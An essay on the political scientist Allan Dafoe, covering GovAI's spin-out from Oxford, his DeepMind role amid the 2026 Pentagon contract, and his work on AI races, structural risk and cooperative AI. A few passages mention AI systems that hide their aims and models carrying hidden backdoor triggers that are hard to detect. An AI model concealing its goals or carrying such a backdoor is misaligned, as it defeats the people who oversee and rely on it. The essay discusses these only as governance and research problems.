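# Allan Dafoe: from the Centre for the Governance of AI to Google DeepMind

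## The move from Oxford to DeepMind in 2021 and the reasons for it

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on the safety and governance of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. He previously founded and directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. He studied war before he turned to AI. Until 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe* profile, he researched peace between the great powers and reputation and honour as motives for fighting. He also taught statistics to doctoral students.

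Dafoe began doctoral study at Cornell, in a department specialising in the social study of technology, and took his doctorate at Berkeley. Accounts of his dissertation topic differ. IGCC, a University of California institute that had him as a dissertation fellow, lists it as terrorism deterrence in *Allan Dafoe*. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the host took the thesis to be about technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and shapes society more than people's choices shape it. Dafoe did not correct him, and described determinism as the first chapter of his academic life and great-power politics as the second.

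Dafoe helped start the field of AI governance, which covers both the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI and the study of them. Much of his work is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is better than skilled humans at most tasks. His present job concerns frontier models, which are large general-purpose systems, such as Gemini, at or near the limit of current capability.

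### GovAI at Oxford

Sources give different founding years for GovAI because it was set up in stages. In 2016 Dafoe's circle at Yale formed the Global Politics of AI Research Group. The Governance of AI Program started at Oxford in 2017 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, the year Dafoe published his research agenda for the field. The Centre was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-range risks to humanity. The independent non-profit that now uses the name dates from 2021, though GovAI's staff date their mission to 2016.

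GovAI was small. For 2020, its last full year at Oxford, it reported nine core researchers, 21 affiliates and collaborators, and 15 academic publications. Its funders included the Future of Life Institute, the European Research Council and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that backs a lot of AI safety research.

"The Windfall Clause" proposed that AI developers promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if they ever captured an extremely large share of the world economy. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans on how they wanted AI managed. With Toby Shevlane, Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Computer-security researchers often find that disclosing a software flaw helps defenders more, but Shevlane and Dafoe argued that nobody should assume the same for AI. Dafoe was also working with DeepMind researchers before he joined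 the company. Six of his seven co-authors on a long paper that year about cooperation among AI systems worked there.

GovAI's alumni have probably mattered as much as its papers. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead it, went to OpenAI. She is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and advises the prime minister on AI. Shevlane runs a forecasting company, Mantic. Lennart Heim arrived on a three-month fellowship with little experience. Within two years policymakers were regularly asking his advice on controlling AI through its computing hardware, and he left for RAND, the American research organisation. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* records two more staff members, Anne le Roux and Emma Bluemke, leaving for Anthropic, and former fellows taking jobs at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Dafoe was an early example of a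 common move from studying AI companies to working for them.

### The exit from the university

DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role, and he wanted to continue at GovAI as well. GovAI explained in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that Oxford ruled out a dual appointment and said GovAI could not remain an Oxford centre without one. GovAI's leaders decided to take the organisation out of the university.

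GovAI's staff had already considered becoming a non-profit, which would carry much less administrative overhead. Most of GovAI's members also already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Oxford's refusal forced the move, but the staff presented it as one that also had advantages.

GovAI relaunched as a non-profit in October 2021. The Centre for Effective Altruism lent it legal status as its fiscal sponsor, and the staff raised $3.8 million. Ben Garfinkel, who had been with the group for five years, became acting director. Dafoe was first announced as continuing co-leader, but he ended up with a smaller role as president and a member of a five-person advisory board. Some accounts date these events to 2022, but GovAI's own annual report confirms that it "spun out of Oxford University in 2021".

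One reader of the announcement saw a severe conflict of interest, doubting that a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study regulation freely when AI regulation could move the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind and Google. GovAI replied that its staff had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts. They expected to build a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia, and to have people recuse themselves from decisions where they had a clear interest, for instance if GovAI ever ranked laboratories by how responsibly they behaved. They published a conflict-of-interest policy after the relaunch. GovAI also acknowledged that its earlier policy work had seldom taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation, so there had been little for the conflict to affect.

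Dafoe's formal tie to GovAI has weakened since then. In a biography dated 16 July 2024, he still called himself a trustee. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed him only as an affiliate. GovAI's four directors are Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner, none of whom works for an AI company. Three other affiliates, out of about two dozen, also work at Google DeepMind.

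GovAI drew on $4.2 million in donations in 2023. Its named large donors were Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation and the Fickel Family Foundation, none of which is an AI developer. Another large donor was anonymous. GovAI also expected a new Open Philanthropy grant to cover most of its costs for two years. On these figures, GovAI depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, and there is no sign that it depends on Google.

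At DeepMind, Dafoe first led a team called Long-term Strategy and Governance. The *Allan Dafoe* page of CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, shows him in that post while he was still president of GovAI. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, in charge of a small team that tested models for dangerous abilities, advised on policy and planned for AGI. GovAI's page now lists him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. The new title is more senior but omits the word "safety". It is unclear whether he also gave up any duties, since the change of wording is weak evidence either way and no public source names a new head of frontier safety. Public policy is a colleague's job. The June 2026 podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Larter, 2026) introduced Owen Larter as DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs.

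### The case for working inside

While running GovAI, Dafoe informally advised Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg, another of its founders, on the safety, governance and strategy of AGI. Explaining the move, he told 80,000 Hours that he could do this better as an employee, because an insider understands the decisions the company faces and can reach many decision-makers besides Hassabis and Legg.

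Dafoe argued that at pivotal moments in history, much depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals, and on what the people present have ready to propose. He thinks AGI is probably the most important development in history and that DeepMind is very likely to influence it. Someone who believes both will want good advice to be available when DeepMind makes important decisions.

Dafoe also wanted to strengthen leaders with the right character. He looked for people who understood the full stakes, cared about safety, were competent enough to build the technology well (good intentions in "clumsy hands" can still end badly), and were wise enough to make hard choices under uncertainty. Hassabis and Legg impressed him on all of these counts.

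This argument is surprising from a scholar who has spent years explaining how little individual will counts against structural pressure. The two views are compatible, because Dafoe thinks individuals play a large role only in rare moments of crisis or unusual leverage. But the argument then depends on whether a given decision about AI falls in such a moment, and whether the trusted individuals have the final say on it.

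Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has reached the opposite conclusion about where safety-minded people should work. In October 2026 he published an appeal to them titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Dafoe gave his reasons before the events of 2026, which cast doubt on several of his premises.

The first strain came from a reorganisation on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described a shift away from daily management and towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including the development of Gemini, and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. This need not be a loss for an adviser on AGI strategy, since Hassabis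 still works on strategy. But decisions about particular models now go through Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, and Dafoe's stated reasons for joining did not concern the character of either man.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left Google the same week, after 27 years, to found a company. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company leaves room for choices that are not purely in the company's financial interest, which is a point against Dafoe's move to DeepMind.

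### The 2026 defence contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for classified work, and on 1 May the Department of War named it among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The government may use Google's models for any lawful purpose except domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the BBC's reporting.

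Much depends on who decides what counts as appropriate. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that Google accepts it cannot veto uses and agrees to change its safety filters when the government asks. Anthropic refused comparable terms. Any Google executive who wanted to refuse could see that the Pentagon had responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic went to court over the label.

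Turner's experience is the closest thing to a test of whether someone can influence a lab from inside, though it is only one case. He spent two months trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon, and wrote a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts. His proposal reached Hassabis, the person at the centre of Dafoe's argument. By Turner's account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026 after he resigned, Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and it sat with them until Google signed. Senior managers had meanwhile insisted that Google would not sign. Turner says he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he judges Google's restrictions to be weaker than OpenAI's, and in substance no restrictions at all.

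This account comes only from Turner, whose proposal failed. He reports that Hassabis says Google's AI principles have not changed. Dafoe is also better placed than Turner was, because he is a senior director whose job is to advise, whereas Turner was a researcher lobbying outside his remit. Still, the episode shows that access to Hassabis does not guarantee influence. The proposal reached him and nothing followed, either because he did not want to fight for it or because the decision was not his. One July 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, traces the second possibility back to the sale of DeepMind, holding that Hassabis sold to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen. If that is right, even a condition set by a founder at the sale did not bind Google twelve years later.

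Others besides Turner objected. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents openly signed a staff letter asking Google to reject all classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. In May, Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind staff in Britain had voted to unionise. A Google director resigned in June. In 2018, several resignations and a petition with roughly 4,000 signatures had been enough to make Google abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, but this time the contract remained in place.

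Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October. Sofia Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. She had complained earlier that when staff raised concerns, management encouraged them to trust the leadership. Andreas Kirsch raised an objection closer to Dafoe's field, telling the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were too weak for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings or the safe development of superintelligence in the future. A Google spokesperson replied that the company reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, and that employees have safe channels for raising concerns.

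This narrows Dafoe's case but doesn't refute it. Advice from inside seems most useful on questions that DeepMind settles for itself, such as how to test a new model before release, and his team has spent most of its effort on those questions. Trust in Hassabis and Legg did very little to help the people who objected to a contract between Alphabet and a government.

Working inside the company also limits what people can say publicly. Liguori said that in principle she may not criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear for their careers if they speak. There is no public record of what Dafoe advised on the contract, if anyone asked him. If his terms of employment resemble hers, outsiders can't infer from this whether he supported or opposed it.

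## His account of how competition makes AI dangerous

Dafoe joined DeepMind because he thinks individuals can matter a great deal at rare moments. Most of his scholarship, though, concerns ordinary times, when people who push for change meet resistance. He set out his theory of those times in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), for which he reviewed 60 works from three leading journals on technology and society.

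Scholars in that field mostly used the word "determinism" to dismiss an opponent. They had closely studied how people designed particular machines, such as the bicycle, and found people with rival ideas and interests making choices. Researchers who studied centuries of change were much more likely to conclude that technology follows its own path. Dafoe thinks both groups were right about what they had studied. Talking to 80,000 Hours, he imagined a scientist who notices that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. Experts on wind and thrown stones would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because nobody knew the cause. But they could fairly ask for a cause, and Dafoe offers one for the long trends in technology.

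Dafoe argues that military and economic competition drives communities to adopt new technology. A community can choose whatever technology it likes, but it needs resources to maintain its way of life and must eventually withstand its neighbours. Once one group adopts a technology that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose ground. Dafoe answered the old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that competition "forces us through".

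### Japan and the limits of choice

His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Japan stopped developing firearms while Europeans kept improving theirs. Dafoe overstates this when he says the Japanese lost the technology altogether, since many domains kept matchlock muskets.

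In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with steamships that moved against the wind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, handed over white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would be back in a year with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. Its leaders sent people abroad to learn Western industry, and by the Second World War Japan could fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

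Few cases are as clear as Japan's. The sea protected it for two centuries, whereas most countries feel a threat early and adapt before anyone attacks. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another. The comparison is a good one, but adapting early also makes his theory hard to test. When a government builds something for fear of falling behind, a historian can credit competition or an ideology of national greatness, and Dafoe concedes that the evidence often fits both. He also accepts that military competition has declined. His British example fits the theory less well than the Japanese one. He says local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy and survived until the Second World War made their cost intolerable, but Parliament had already voted for a national grid in 1926.

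Critics also object on political grounds. According to Dotson (2015), scholars of technology widely recognise that technological determinism has an antidemocratic slant. People who believe that AGI is coming whatever they do may stop asking whether they want it. Dafoe replies that reformers need to know where the system will cancel out their efforts, so they can work where their changes will last.

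He applies this to his own field. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Dafoe suggests that the market might have produced the method without them, perhaps two years later, because companies can't sell assistants that ignore instructions. He still thinks safety research is a good bet, but he would direct more of it to problems that customers won't pay anyone to solve in time, such as an AI system that hides its aims.

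This is sound advice for someone choosing between research projects, but it is less useful to a citizen who wants to refuse the technology. The Japanese case is more encouraging to that citizen than Dafoe allows, because Japan's refusal lasted some 200 years, until a stronger power chose to end it. So by Dafoe's own theory, refusal can last as long as every serious rival also refuses or stays away.

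### The 2018 research agenda

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) turned these concerns into a programme for a new field. He asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming and could, with a big push, build AI within 6 to 24 months that outperforms humans in strategic areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He then asked what the laboratory, governments and the public should have ready by then. He divided this preparation into three fields, which he compared to the parts of planning a new city.

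| Field | Counterpart in the city | Some of its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | The price and strength of steel | Which capabilities will come first? Will they come gradually or all at once? How much does safety cost, and can outsiders check it? |
| AI politics | Developers, residents and businesses with conflicting aims | Will AI strengthen dictators? How will countries respond to mass unemployment? When will states take control of AI research? What starts a race, and what ends one? |
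| Ideal governance | The master plan | What values do different peoples share? Which institutions could keep AI safe without sliding into tyranny? |

Dafoe left most of these questions open. He listed a wide range of views on how many resources safety would require. In the most pessimistic view, building a safe superintelligence is like landing on the moon without any test launches, and safety takes more resources than the rest of development combined. He was more concrete about politics. Dictators have always needed soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. Public opinion could also move faster than governments want. Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade Americans that the Soviet satellite Sputnik was unimportant, but within months public alarm had redirected US technology policy. Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed field.

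He named four routes to catastrophe:

- Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow.
- AI could bring about a war between great powers, for instance by giving a large advantage to whoever strikes first.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, which could end in extinction.
- Competition could wear away what people care about, as each actor gives up a little more of its values to keep its power and wealth.

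Competition contributes to at least three of the four dangers. The last comes entirely from competition, and is the 2015 theory applied to the future. Competition also increases the danger of misaligned AI, because safety work takes time that a racing developer thinks it can't spare.

Dafoe defined a technology race as a contest with large gains from being ahead of others. Those gains tempt competitors to give up safety, transparency and even democracy for a better chance of winning. He thought it plausible that AI safety depends almost entirely on developers being very cautious before they deploy a powerful system, and a race makes each of them less cautious than would be best for all. He was less sure which races are most dangerous. If close races are, as many people assume, whoever is ahead should probably stop their capabilities from spreading. Dafoe asked whether this conclusion was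 robust and pointed to an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

Several of these questions have since become common subjects of research or policy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a growing literature on how the risk of a race depends on what rivals know about one another and on the gap between them. That literature began with a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Dafoe had cited. Economists now study these races too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a new model of firms racing towards AGI by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn.

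Dafoe's policy questions included how anyone might cut off access to computing power, and by 2022 the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He also asked what tools a state could use against an AI company, and in 2026 the Pentagon used one when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Companies and government institutes now routinely measure what models can do. Ideal governance has had no comparable success. Dafoe thanked dozens of people who were already thinking about the same problems, so the list is better evidence of his foresight than of his influence.

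### Structural risk

A year later Dafoe gave the argument a name that is still used, structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, complained that analysts sorted every danger into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, or accident, where the system does something its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from the conditions in which people build and use a technology, such as rivalry between states. One sign of it, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested, is that changing the behaviour of any one person or company would leave the danger about the same. After an avalanche, they wrote, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

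Their best example is a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but these engineers had both commercial and career incentives to take the risk.

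Structural risk can also arise when a technology works as intended. One well-known account attributes the First World War partly to Europe's railways. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, so each had reason to move first and none could easily stop. Historians still argue about how much this mattered. Dafoe's other favourite example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American and Soviet leaders, acting as the legitimate heads of their states, risked nuclear war with weapons that had no defect.

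The crisis supports his account less neatly than he suggests. According to his own argument for advising Hassabis, individuals matter most at such moments. Rivalry explains how the two leaders got into danger, but two others might not have got out of it.

Dafoe thinks testing an AI model can't reveal the dangers competition creates, just as inspecting a locomotive couldn't have revealed the mobilisation problem. Suppose AI makes it much easier to track missile submarines. A test can measure how well a model does this, but not whether a rival government, afraid of losing its submarines, would fire first in a crisis and start a war that might not involve any AI. The rival's decision would depend on its fears, its other weapons and what it believes about its enemy.

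Structural risk is hard to separate from accidents and misuse, since most disasters combine bad incentives with some malice or incompetence. Dafoe now calls it an "upstream" category that makes accidents and misuse more or less likely, which mostly resolves the problem of definition. Reducing structural risks is harder. He thinks they need action by governments, often several together, and a laboratory can do little on its own. Google DeepMind's safety researchers, including Dafoe, count structural risks as one of four areas of danger, but their technical work concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

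### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Dafoe helped to show that making AI safer may not be enough if competitors cut corners. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model he co-wrote. The programmers explained how it works in Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

Each developer in the model chooses a level of performance and a level of safety. Higher performance improves the chance of beating rivals but also raises the chance of a disaster. A curve shows the best performance available at each level of safety, similar to an investor's trade-off between risk and return. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so developers can get the same performance with less danger, or more performance with the same danger. People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer,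 which economists call risk compensation. It cancels only part of the benefit of seat belts, but competition between developers can make it cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

In an invented example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and only the winner deploys its system. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each company 400. Each can build a careful version, with a 2% chance of disaster, or a bold one, with a 20% chance. A bold version always beats a careful one, and two versions of the same kind are equally likely to win.

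If both companies start with the careful version, each can expect 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 400 = 41. A company that switched to the bold version would be sure to win, but could expect only 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so neither switches.

Now a new safety method halves both risks, to 1% and 10%. If both companies stay careful, each expects 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 400 = 45.5. A company that switches alone expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so one switches. Its rival then expects −40 if it stays careful and 5 if it switches, so it switches too. Both are now much worse off than before the invention, and the chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10%.

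Every further safety gain would lower the risk, because the companies in this example have reached the performance boundary, the model's term for the point where nobody can build anything bolder. But the total risk would fall below the original 2% only if the bold version became more than ten times safer than it was at the start. The odd implication for policy is that small safety improvements do the most good among reckless developers, who are already at the boundary, while among fairly careful developers they may mostly lead to extra performance. DeepMind presents itself as a careful developer, so on this model it has reason to ask what its rivals, and its own managers, will do with each new safety method.

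Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk highly unlikely in practice, because it requires both a safety method that works at every level of performance, as in the example, and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Losing only part of the benefit is much more plausible.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gave the possibility more prominence in a related model of two states. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. The risk depends on how much each state knows, how steep the trade-off between safety and performance is, and how hostile the states are to each other. Greater hostility never lowers the risk. The effect of a close race varies, which answers the question Dafoe left open in 2018. A state far behind gives up, and one that has drawn level has less need to take risks. The danger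 comes from a hostile state that is somewhat behind, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety and may push the leader to do the same.

Safety research can still help, but how much depends on who is competing and on what terms. Obvious remedies may also work less well than expected. For instance, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor does not reliably make a race safer when the rivals differ only slightly in how much they care about safety.

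### Cheaper models and the hope of defence

These models include only a handful of competitors, but falling costs could bring in many more. Dafoe relies on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which makes training an AI system of a given ability roughly ten times cheaper every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Rules that apply to a few large companies would then not cover many of the people able to build such a system.

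Dafoe thinks the publication of model weights is probably the largest source of proliferation. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, study it or retrain it. He grants that this is valuable to scientists and developers, but objects that publication can't be reversed. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it hosts can add safeguards or change who has access, but once it has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation, including among criminals. Google has released AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, but is more guarded with its frontier models. Its practice is weak evidence for his argument, because it also has a commercial reason for caution.

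Dafoe is hopeful because training costs take time to fall, and a two-year-old model is much weaker than the best current one. Responsible developers might therefore keep control of the newest models and use them to defend everyone against people misusing older ones. He calls this "the win condition". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was uneasy that it requires a responsible developer to be in the lead at all times, but could not think of an alternative.

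Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defended open weights on different grounds, arguing that good actors have far more money than bad ones and can outspend them. Dafoe answers that this depends on the balance between offence and defence, meaning what an attacker must spend to do damage compared with what a defender must spend to prevent or repair it. If defenders have $100 for every $1 the attackers have, they are safe if each dollar of attack takes $1 to counter, but not if it takes $200.

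The ratio varies widely by field. Software companies can often patch a flaw soon after someone finds it, but Dafoe thinks people in AI have relied too heavily on the comparison with software. He and Shevlane had earlier made the same point about publishing research. A new pathogen does much of its damage before a vaccine reaches most people. Social habits also change slowly, although people can learn not to transfer money just because they see a familiar face on a video call. His hope is therefore most convincing for computer security and least convincing for biological weapons, where even a weaker model might be enough for someone who wants to cause harm.

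The cost of training is falling, and the price of using a trained model of a given ability has also dropped steeply. The price of use is separate from the cost of training, so its fall doesn't show that Dafoe's tenfold estimate for training was too low.

A group that could never afford to train a model may easily afford to run one, which affects who can use a dangerous ability. A developer that keeps the weights private can still watch for misuse and refuse service. Once it publishes them, attackers don't have to wait for training to become cheap, and defenders lose their head start.

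## Cooperative AI and international coordination

Dafoe's account of competition implies that better safety methods will not be enough. He told 80,000 Hours that even solving alignment, or making AI systems do what their operators intend, would not guarantee a good outcome, and that a good outcome might not strictly require it. He described global coordination as "almost a necessary and sufficient condition".

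Alignment alone would not prevent conflict, because the operators of AI systems have rivals. If every great power had AI that obeyed it perfectly, each system would pursue its own government's interests against the others', and the governments could still fight or risk a war that none of them wanted. Dafoe argues that the nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War may have done humanity more harm, in expectation, than the world wars did. Harm can also occur without rivalry between states. In the flash crash of 2010, trading programs that made sense in normal conditions triggered one another's selling, and share prices collapsed within minutes.

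Other writers agree with this half of the argument. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks an existential failure is most likely to come from problems other than individual misaligned systems, and borrows Dafoe's term "structural risk" for them. The essay *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* gives a different reason for worry, that obedient AI concentrates power in whoever operates it.

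To support the stronger claim, Dafoe imagines that researchers have solved 90% of alignment. Their models behave as intended within certain limits, but nobody can trust them beyond them. A world that could act together would use the models only within those limits. It could also appoint a reasonable decision maker to judge how much risk to take.

This works only if people know where the limits are. An AI system that hides its aims would look safe in places where it isn't, and even a perfectly coordinated world could make that mistake. Dafoe himself considers this a problem worth solving early. The decision maker would also hold the kind of concentrated power that the *Symbiosis* essay warns about. The argument depends mostly on global coordination, and a world able to agree on anything could also agree not to build AGI. Dafoe calls the claim a strong one that helps to motivate his case, and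 it is best read that way. His research programme needs only the weaker claim, which is much harder to dispute.

### Four parts of cooperation

The programme dates from Dafoe's last full year at Oxford, when *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on helping people and machines to improve their joint welfare. The paper argued that most AI research had tried to make single systems more intelligent. In *Cooperative AI* (2021), published in *Nature*, Dafoe and co-authors argued that scientists should reconceive AI as deeply social.

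Dafoe and colleagues divided cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrated all four with self-driving cars and with pandemics.

A self-driving car needs to understand what others on the road want and believe, such as whether a pedestrian staring at a phone has noticed the car. Governments preparing for a pandemic need to understand one another well enough to agree on how to divide the costs fairly, even though some countries face more danger and some can pay more.

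Communication is easy when interests coincide. For example, a car that has stopped in a narrow car park only needs a way to signal that it is waiting for a space. When interests conflict, each side has a reason to deceive and to expect deception. A government may hide an outbreak, for instance. Speed also matters, because diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process during the Cuban missile crisis, and the American and Soviet governments later set up a hotline.

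Negotiators hold back information because the other side could use it against them. In his interview, Dafoe suggested that each side could put an AI delegate in a sealed box with the other's delegate. The delegates could share information freely because only a proposed deal, or the news that there was none, would leave the box.

Commitment is the ability to make a promise that others can rely on. A driver may let another car into the lane only if it will cross the lane and not stay in it. Countries may promise to share medical supplies and then keep them when a disease arrives. Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that make cooperation easier. They range from seller ratings on a website to the World Trade Organization, where a country that cheats in one dispute can expect that to count against it in later ones.

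Much of this comes from the study of war, Dafoe's earlier field. Wars are expensive, so there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Political scientists attribute the failure to reach it mainly to poor information or to a commitment problem, where neither side can bind itself to keep the deal. James Fearon, who developed much of this theory, spoke at a 2020 workshop on cooperative AI that GovAI helped organise at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

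### How a commitment changes the game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a commitment problem. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1, though each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This happens even when both understand the game, and talking beforehand would not help, because a player loses nothing by breaking a promise.

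Now suppose A can bind itself, in a way that B can verify, to cooperate if and only if B does. B can no longer get 5, because that requires A to cooperate while B defects. B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3. The commitment has to be conditional, because if A bound itself to cooperate whatever happened, B would defect and get 5.

B must also believe the commitment. Suppose B thinks it is genuine with probability *p* and expects A to defect if it is not. Cooperating gives B an average of 3*p*, and defecting gives 1, so B cooperates if *p* is greater than one third. This threshold is low because B loses only 1 point by being cheated. If B got −10 instead of 0 when cheated, *p* would have to exceed 11/13, or about 85%. Governments that could lose a war if the other side cheats are closer to the second case, which is one reason arms control depends so heavily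 on inspection.

A slowdown in AI development has a similar structure. The first essays from the DeepMind Institute, a forum Google DeepMind set up to debate AGI, raise the idea of independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of frontier models, according to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026). A laboratory might refuse to slow down first but agree if it could verify that its rivals were slowing down too.

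People already use reputation, contracts and trusted third parties to make promises credible, and AI might add to these. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that anyone can test a copy of an AI model on many past disputes before trusting it with a new one, which nobody can do with a human judge. Dafoe finds an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman the most compelling. Two rival AI systems would together build a third, each checking that the other had not hidden a bias in it, and then hand the decisions over to it.

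Dafoe says nobody should count on this. Checking that a jointly built AI has no secret loyalties is a difficult alignment problem, because a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour completely, and current methods struggle to find one. Coordinating this way would therefore require solving much of alignment first, which weakens his claim that good outcomes might not require alignment.

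### Skill, niceness and the evidence

When Wiblin objected that today's chatbots already seem cooperative, Dafoe replied that they are nice, but that his programme is about the skill of finding deals that leave everyone involved better off and getting the parties to keep them. Someone selling a house wants an AI negotiator to represent them faithfully and still reach a deal if a good one exists, not to be generous to the buyer. Dafoe expects the market to produce loyal delegates of this kind, so a chatbot's niceness to a single user is a poor guide to what will happen when two delegates bargain.

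The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped to found, has measuring cooperative skill as one of its aims. The 2020 paper led to the foundation's creation with $15 million, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Dafoe says the foundation has found benchmarks especially useful, because researchers compete to improve whatever a good test measures. It has supported contests on two benchmarks, Melting Pot and Concordia. Melting Pot puts agents into simple game worlds with unfamiliar partners. In Concordia, agents based on language models negotiate and tackle shared problems in written scenarios.

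Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results of the 2024 Concordia contest in December 2025. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation in new situations, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Models have improved so much since 2024 that these results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

The best-known evidence that AI can help people cooperate is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in 2024. Dafoe was not an author, but he cites it as a promising example. Small groups in Britain considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age, and each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted possible statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those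 predictions to hold a simulated vote, then showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

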